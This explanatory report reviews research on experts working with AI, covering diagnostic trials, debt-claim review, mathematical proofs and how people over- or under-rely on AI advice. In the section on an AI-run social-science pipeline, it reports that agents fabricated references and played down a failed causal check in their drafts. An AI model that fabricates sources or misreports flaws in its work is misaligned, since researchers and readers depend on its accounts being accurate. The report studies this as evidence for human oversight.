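A trial in rheumatology shows that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Johannes Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three published cases. They randomly assigned half to use Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in Europe. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time with the AI and 35.0% without it, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

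Doctors who used their ordinary resources did just as well as doctors with AI. The doctors with AI had first answered without it and were right 22% of the time, and their accuracy then rose by 11 points. Without the other group for comparison, one would conclude that the AI had caused this increase.

The AI, Prof. Valmed, did save time. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without it, which could matter in a busy clinic if accuracy doesn't suffer. It also made them overconfident. After using it, they rated their confidence at 57% on average but were right only a third of the time. On its own, the AI was right in 33.3% of cases, the same as the doctors who used it, so it could do little to improve their accuracy on these three cases.

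*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain in dermatology, but the study had no separate control group. In it, 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

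The published counts also imply that the AI alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. In 48 decisions, though, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these. They did worst when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, abandoning a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases. The doctor and the AI were both wrong at first in only 44 decisions, so the team could have scored at most 94%.

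### The average gain, and the AI alone

Tretow, Ergon and colleagues combined 42 studies that compared doctors with and without a language model. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the AI improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor with AI would do better than about 59% of doctors without it. The benefit varied widely by medical field and by model, and most trials took place in simulated settings.

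This average has hardly changed as more studies have been added. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), part of the same project, found a gain of 0.20 from the 15 studies available a year earlier. Language models improved a great deal over that period, but the stable average is only weak evidence that better models don't help doctors more, because trials test models much older than the newest ones. For example, a paper Everett and colleagues published in 2026 still tested a version of GPT-4.

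Those newer models do score higher on their own. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April, compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors. In its most realistic experiment, o1 and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses for 76 emergency patients in Boston, using only the written hospital records. They did this at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission to a ward. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which had come from the AI.

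When patients arrived and their records held the least information, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By admission, o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to less than 3 points (81.6% to 78.9%). The lists of diagnoses were hard to grade, and the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors working with o1, and one cannot tell from their percentages alone how much a team could have gained. The comparison also left out what an emergency doctor learns by looking at and listening to a patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, calls it "too optimistic" to say that the AI beat doctors at emergency room decisions, because it was giving second opinions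 on a diagnosis and did not have to manage patients in real time.

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, the cases from both of Goh's trials. On the diagnostic cases, its median score was 97%, not significantly above GPT-4's 92%. On the treatment cases, doctors using GPT-4 had scored about as well as GPT-4 alone (41% and 42%), but o1-preview, released within a year of the trial, scored 89%.

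Some of that jump may come from the scoring. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published critique by allenlimd, argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors on the treatment cases "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority". Goh's team had already found that longer answers to these cases scored higher, and their scoring did not penalize wrong suggestions. A model can therefore gain points by listing more options without making better decisions. The emergency cases are more convincing evidence of the AI's ability because graders judged how close the list came to the patient's actual diagnosis.

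### From vignettes to patients

A vignette supplies the facts that a doctor must normally find by questioning and examining the patient. Trials in working clinics include that step and can follow what happens to the patients afterwards.

The largest success so far is in breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers and colleagues reported a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each scan, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The trial did not test screening by AI alone, so it can show only that AI helped radiologists, not whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

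The researchers could count the misses because they also recorded "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. A programme that detects more cancers may be finding slow-growing ones that would never have done harm, whereas a fall in interval cancers suggests that it is catching dangerous ones earlier. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI improves detection, but only weak evidence that it improves patients' health.

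*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in general practice in Kenya. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat people without a doctor present. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and offer advice without being asked, with a red alert for apparently serious mistakes.

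One of the officers, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, which can be a sign of a heart defect. She said the child would have gone home if AI Consult had not prompted her to make a referral to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

Cases like this were too rare, or their effects too slow, to show up in the main result. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate favoured the tool but was still not significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics; at one, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the tool. The trial did not test the AI alone.

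The officers' written work did improve. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. These results are the basis for the headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial. However, the tool also made the notes more complete, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better. OpenAI had reported similar gains from an earlier study of AI Consult, run with Penda Health, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits.

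Better decisions may not have changed the outcome because so few patients were doing badly. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so the trial could not detect a modest improvement. Agweyu and colleagues mention an estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Leaving this much advice unused would limit the benefit of even a very accurate tool.

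### Why some trials found gains

The trials and studies that allow a comparison with AI alone fall into a pattern:

| Task | Source of the score without AI | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | Separate group | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment, ordinary chatbot | Separate group | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, AI first | First answers of the other group | 75% | 85% | 87% |
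| Diagnosis, doctor first | Same doctors' first answers | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Rheumatology cases | Separate group | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Dermatology questions | Same doctors' first answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The team did not score higher than the AI alone in any of these studies. When doctors improved, their scores moved towards the AI's, so they had little to gain from an AI that was no better than they were, as in the rheumatology trial.

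This also helps explain why AI tends to help doctors more when they have less experience of the disease. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, AI help raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, while expert specialists showed no clear gain. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar split for rare blood diseases. Severin Schramm and colleagues also found one in a study of people reading MRI scans, which AuntMinnieEurope covered in May 2026. In that study, the AI itself was more accurate when an experienced reader described the scan to it.

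Senior doctors can also benefit from AI help. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 bone and joint doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing an AI's suggestions. Mid-career doctors' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and senior doctors' rose from 59% to 83%. The diseases were so rare that even the senior doctors had plenty of room to improve. Part of both gains may have come from seeing the cases twice.

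An accurate AI can help doctors only if its answers reach them in a usable form. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided doctors, but doctors with access to it scored only 2 points higher. Doctors closed more than half of the gap between themselves and the AI in the dermatology study and in both versions of Everett and colleagues' procedure, where everyone received a full AI answer to every case. The form of that answer may also matter. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a standard answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

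The treatment trial does not fit this explanation, since doctors using an ordinary chatbot scored nearly as well as the chatbot alone. This may be because they could add GPT-4's suggestions to their own list and score points for them. To benefit from a better diagnosis, a doctor often has to give up their own, which means judging which one is right. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found a similar difference between creating content and choosing among fixed options. But Goh's two trials also differed in their cases and scoring, so they cannot show whether the type of task explains the different results.

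Some of the difference between trials also comes from how researchers measured the gain. Studies that compare doctors with their own first answers include the benefit of a second attempt. In the rheumatology trial, ordinary resources produced the same improvement. Grading written answers can exaggerate the benefit, because AI help makes answers longer and more complete. In Kenya, the tool clearly improved what clinicians wrote, but the trial could not establish that it made their patients more likely to recover.

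## What has AI help done for experts in law, mathematics and research?

In a study of legal work, people with AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone, unlike doctors using language models. The study dealt with default judgments, which courts give to the side that sued when the other side never responds. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who might notice that a company has not proved its claim. Staff have about four minutes per case.

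### Checking debt claims

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first had research assistants audit 188 cases that the court had already decided in favour of the company that had sued. In 4% of the cases, they found a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

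The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it finds the likely pages in the case file and copies the relevant quotes and tables. A program discards any quote it cannot find in the original. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the evidence.

To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave them 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students would see the assistant's recommendations.

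| Requirement | What the reviewer must confirm | Students alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment | Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance | Evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Address | Evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
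| Ownership | The complaint names everyone who later bought the debt, and evidence supports the chain of sales | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement | A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Declaration | Someone who knows the records has signed a sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Consistent request | The company asks for no more than it did in its complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

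The team beat both the students and the AI on every requirement except the last. On average, the students scored about 88% alone, the AI 93% and the team 94%. The gain over unaided students is solid, and the assistant also cut the time per requirement by about a quarter. The team's lead of about one percentage point over the AI is not statistically significant. It amounts to about two of the 204 reviews in each group, and the ground truth was a majority vote of three research assistants, who disagreed on up to 12% of cases for some requirements.

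Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most of the paperwork was in order. The 204 reviews covered 1,428 requirements, of which only 89 were defective. A reviewer who approved everything would have been right 94% of the time, as often as the team, while missing every defect. The published rates imply that students caught 67 of the 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant, and that their false alarms fell by about half. Most of the additional defects they caught were in the "consistent request" requirement, where students caught 11 of 18 alone and 17 with the assistant. Accuracy on that requirement barely changed because false alarms rose too. Worledge and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the AI alone, so it is unclear how well it detected defects by itself.

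The AI was wrong about 100 times, and the students caught most of those mistakes, though the paper gives no exact rate. If they had added no errors of their own, the team would have been wrong fewer than about 50 times. It was wrong about 90 times, so roughly 40 or more of its errors came from overruling the AI when it was right. These errors cancelled most of the gain from correcting the AI.

Students saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, and three of these also had the clearest gains in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where people can check an answer faster than they can find one.

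Court staff may benefit more or less from AI help than the students did. They know the work better but have less time and no explicit checklist. The court had rejected none of 92 cases sampled from all requests for a default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to rule out such a judgment. That gives staff more room to improve than the students had, but also more temptation to accept whatever the AI recommends. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

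### Three decisions in an AI research project

The law students checked every recommendation, but Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tried having AI agents carry out a whole social-science project, with a researcher stepping in at only three points.

The agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, take a dataset, propose a question, analyse the data and draft a paper. In the unsupervised version, they did all of this without human intervention. In the supervised version, the data preparation and statistics were run by fixed code instead of code the model wrote for the task. A researcher also decided which question to pursue, whether the method for establishing cause and effect was sound, and whether to publish. The researcher had to make the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, which made it harder to favour a method for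 the answer it gave.

The main experiment had 200 runs, with 25 supervised and 25 unsupervised runs on each of four datasets. Three experts judged by majority vote whether each study was feasible, whether its causal method was credible and whether its text matched its results. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of unsupervised runs and 16% of supervised ones. Made-up references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and three supervised ones.

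The 16% depends on an unusual definition of failure. A run counted as a success if the researcher spotted a serious flaw and refused to publish, because the flaw had been contained. In one run counted as a success, the agents proposed to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after it began. This only works if the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, and a standard check showed that they had not. The agents played the problem down in their early drafts, and the researcher declined to publish.

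Stopping a bad study is useful, but a researcher who refused to publish anything would have a failure rate of zero. The experts' separate ratings allow a fairer comparison. They found the causal method not credible in 69% of unsupervised runs and 35% of supervised ones, so the supervised version produced about half as many unsound designs. At least 19 of the 100 supervised runs must have had this flaw without counting as failures, presumably because the researcher blocked them. A good part of the remaining improvement in the failure rate therefore came from not publishing. The experts judged the runs without knowing which version they came from, although a record ending in a refusal could only have come from the supervised one.

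A further 80 runs, on two of the datasets, separated the effect of the researcher from the effect of the fixed code:

| Share of runs that failed | Researcher decides at three points | No researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Despite the paper's title, the fixed code made a bigger difference than human attention did. With the fixed code, four runs failed with the researcher involved, compared with seven without. Each cell covers only 20 runs, so that difference could easily be chance.

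This experiment suggests that people can improve on the work of AI alone. But it had no group of researchers working without AI, and a competent economist in such a group might have done better than either AI alone or people working with it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have had far more impressive results with AI, but the evidence consists of accounts of how particular proofs came about rather than randomized experiments.

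Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked with Claude for months before they proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from Alpöge's announcement, which includes a timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

The proof builds on an argument that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis about function fields, which are easier to work with than the whole numbers. His argument relies on multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a function equals zero at a single point and has no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to a setting where they might also work together on the real problem.

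From there Claude did much of the technical work, in an area where Alpöge says he has little mastery. The plan was to chain together operations called theta lifts, each imitating some multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X steps for a sum over the prime powers up to X. Alpöge describes this as one of dozens of such moments, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The written argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any such proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through them before certifying his:

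1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The vetted statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar-looking one? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
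4. Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Two of the checking programs that accepted the proof come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that six checkers accepted this version too.

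### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

In the other prominent case, people became involved after the discovery. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had reduced that only slightly. Progress had been similarly small on finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which took about n³ steps. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard as well.

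An internal Anthropic model found an algorithm that lowers the running times of both 3SUM and APSP. Anthropic gave the model's proof to two specialists, whose paper, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gives running times of n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. The savings are far too small to matter in practice, but they refute the assumption that the exponents could not be lowered below 2 and 3.

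The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. It uses Coppersmith's 1982 multiplication method but skips the operations that serve only unwanted entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of problem, mostly to argue that the multiplication problem must be hard. The same conversions also mean that a fast algorithm for the multiplication problem gives fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

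Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote the proof so that more people could follow it. They cited existing work in place of the parts that the model had reinvented, and removed unnecessary algebra. They also strengthened the result by giving an algorithm for whole numbers that, unlike the model's, doesn't rely on random choices. They extended the method to a problem in which the questions arrive one at a time instead of all at once. Claude then checked the main results in Lean.

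### What a success leaves out

In both cases, people and an AI reached a result together. Neither case includes a score for the person alone or the AI alone, so neither can establish complementarity.

Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude, working alone, failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a different new result. This is consistent with the idea that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but it is only one attempt, and a fair test would give the same model as much time without him. Guidance may add little on other problems. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

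Published successes also don't show how often AI help succeeds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes headlines, but a mathematician who spends six weeks with an AI and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing. If a hundred others had tried equally hard on equally famous problems and failed, the published record might look much the same. The 3SUM paper does report one human failure, noting in a footnote that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods without success.

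In an informal follow-up experiment, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models Coppersmith's paper, another paper that states related conjectures, and notes that her student Shyan Akmal had written by 2023 about their unsuccessful approach. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt produced the algorithm needed for 3SUM. Without Akmal's notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three tries.

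This is better evidence of complementarity than either proof, since the models succeeded with the notes and neither had been enough alone. But it comes from only a handful of runs. Vassilevska Williams also chose the materials after seeing the answer, so she knew that Coppersmith's paper held the missing piece. A researcher without that knowledge might have given the models the wrong paper. The internal model had also found the algorithm without the notes, so a stronger AI may not have needed them.

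### What was left for the expert

The expert's job differed in each field, largely because of who or what could catch mistakes. In the court study, the law set the questions and the assistant did the searching, so the student's only job was to decide whether the quoted evidence was good enough. In the social-science pipeline, the researcher also chose among the questions that the agents proposed, and could stop a study if its causal reasoning was unsound. Code can check past trends, but someone has to decide whether a bad result invalidates the study.

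Lean did most of the error-checking in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the problem and steered towards a promising approach. He could rely on Claude in areas of mathematics he did not know well because Lean's checks would have caught mistakes there. Working this way would be much riskier without such checks. AI can also catch people's mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours.

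Alman and Vassilevska Williams mainly made the model's result understandable and saw how much further it went. They did not choose the approach or steer the model. With the help of AI agents, Karingula and Lovett soon cut the explanation of the central multiplication step from about 18 pages to seven. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, then found a different solution to 3SUM that takes about five pages in all. They argue that understanding and clear exposition may now matter more than small improvements in speed.

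Their simpler method also answered an open question listed by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, by giving faster algorithms for versions of the problem that ask about five numbers, seven, or any larger odd number. Chan and colleagues later found online an AI-generated, Lean-checked solution to 3SUM that seemed to use the same central idea as theirs, but nobody had written an explanation of it.

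## Why do people follow AI advice that is wrong, or ignore advice that is right?

The law students who reviewed debt claims caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they overruled it roughly 40 times when it was right. The clinical officers in Kenya left much good advice unused, and the dermatologists sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Over-reliance and under-reliance need opposite remedies, but both lower a team's accuracy, so an accuracy score alone doesn't show which is the problem.

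Suppose three doctors check the same 100 scans for tumours. For each scan, they give a first answer, see an AI's advice and then give a final answer. All three give the same first answers, which are right on 70 scans. The AI is also right on 70, but not the same 70. One doctor always follows the advice, one never does, and one decides case by case.

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Right at the end: always follows | Right at the end: never follows | Right at the end: case by case |
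|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 70 | 79 |

The doctor who always follows the AI and the doctor who never does both score 70%, though one should be more sceptical and the other less. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that tell them apart:

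relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches to right advice) ÷ (cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice) ÷ (cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong)

The doctor who always follows the AI has a relative AI reliance of 20/20 (100%) and a relative self-reliance of 0/20 (0%). The doctor who never follows it has 0% and 100%. The doctor who decides case by case has 14/20 (70%) and 15/20 (75%).

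Both measures leave out the 60 scans where the doctor's first answer and the advice agree, because we can't tell whether the doctor relied on the AI. An older approach counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including the ten scans that the doctor would have got wrong anyway. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older approach and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

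Neither measure means much on its own. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%. The two figures add up to about 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad. For the doctor who decides case by case, the total is 145%.

This matters for interpreting Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants still switched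 to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they mostly just stuck to their first answers. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study were more discerning. They switched to right advice up to 64% of the time and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 35% of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people's decisions with the best they could make using both their own answers and the AI's. It distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

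### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people who consider advice carefully can misuse it if it rests on evidence they have already taken into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already reflects the key test results.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A blood test favours the disease by 3 to 1, and an independent physical examination counts against it by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 4, a 43% chance of disease, so the doctor leans against the diagnosis. An AI that has seen only the blood test then reports a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1. If the doctor treats this report as independent evidence and multiplies again, the odds become 9 to 4, a 69% chance, and the doctor diagnoses the disease. But the doctor has counted the blood test twice. The AI added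 no information, so the chance of disease is still 43%, and the diagnosis is wrong in 57% of such cases.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a general model of this mistake. In the model, the person and the AI each hold a number of equally informative clues about a yes-or-no question, and three quantities affect how well the person uses the AI's answer:

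- Overlap (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- Awareness is how far the person allows for that overlap.
- Trust (β) is the weight the person gives the AI, as a fraction of the weight they should give it based on the overlap they perceive.

A person with no awareness of the overlap adds up the evidence as

own evidence + β × AI's evidence

and answers "yes" if the total is positive. (Evidence here means the logarithm of the odds, so adding it is the same as multiplying odds in the blood test example.)

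A more capable AI has more clues, but if the person already has most of them, a better AI mainly adds to the evidence the person counts twice, including any misleading clues. Kong and colleagues show that this can make the team less accurate than the person alone when λ > 1 − β/2, where λ is the overlap between the person's clues and the AI's, and β is the person's trust in the AI. At full trust (β = 1), this can happen when the overlap is more than half.

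The harm can be small. With full trust and 90% overlap, the model's formulas imply that a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone would be right 75.1% of the time with an AI that is right 65% of the time. An AI no better than a coin toss would leave the person at 76.0%, so improving it to 65% makes the team slightly worse. The team gets back to 76.0% only when the AI is right about 74% of the time. Lower trust reduces both this harm and the benefit of a strong AI.

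Kong and colleagues then estimated trust from ChatBench, the dataset Riedl and Weidmann also analysed, in which online workers answered questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Their estimate of β was 0.285 (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322), so the workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the rational weight. The workers treated advice that was 95% reliable roughly as if it were 70% reliable.

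Workers overruled GPT-4o too often. When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time, and would have raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o's own 88.4%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers being able to read the AI's reasoning, while the rule used only the AI's average accuracy on each question.

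Double counting hardly mattered in this dataset. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and with trust this low, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before the AI could do harm. The workers' low trust may be partly reasonable, because the rational weight to give the AI's advice depends on how often the AI gets each question right over as many as 50 attempts, which the workers could not have known.

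### Radiologists and an AI looking at the same X-ray

Overlap should matter more when the person and the AI examine the same picture. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. Some read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers scored accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists could be wrong, but most chest conditions have no definitive test, and the main results held under several other versions of the standard.

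The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the AI, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

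Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two mistakes fitted this pattern best: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen on the X-ray. Only the second mistake, double counting, can explain the losses, because it can carry a person past the right answer, as it did in the blood test example. Someone who gives good information too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

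Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and that radiologists should see the AI's prediction only rarely. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests instead that a slightly less accurate AI might help radiologists more if it used information they don't already see.

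### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested over-reliance by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

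The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of all the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three came with wrong advice. If that advice affected only those three, it lowered the doctors' reasoning scores on them by about 28 points on average.

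Not all of that loss comes from doctors abandoning a right answer. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the loss also includes the help that the other doctors got from right advice. Some doctors who got wrong advice might have got the same cases wrong alone. Training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

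People may follow wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. In the Wharton discussion, operations professor Gérard Cachon points out that when an AI is usually right, careful review seldom finds a mistake, so people review less carefully. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when the stakes are higher, such as when a mistake would mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss rather than misjudging the mood of a tweet.

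### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to have people give their own answer first, so they can compare the advice with it. This could also keep the advice from changing how they look for evidence. In a mammography study by Taib and colleagues, which Diagnostic Imaging (2026) covered, false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the image, while true ones did not. The riskiest mistake was a false all-clear, which could lead radiologists to search less thoroughly.

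Answering first is an example of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the remedies that worked, though 20 of their 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) note in *Usable Is Not Enough* that people like such designs less than ones that demand little effort.

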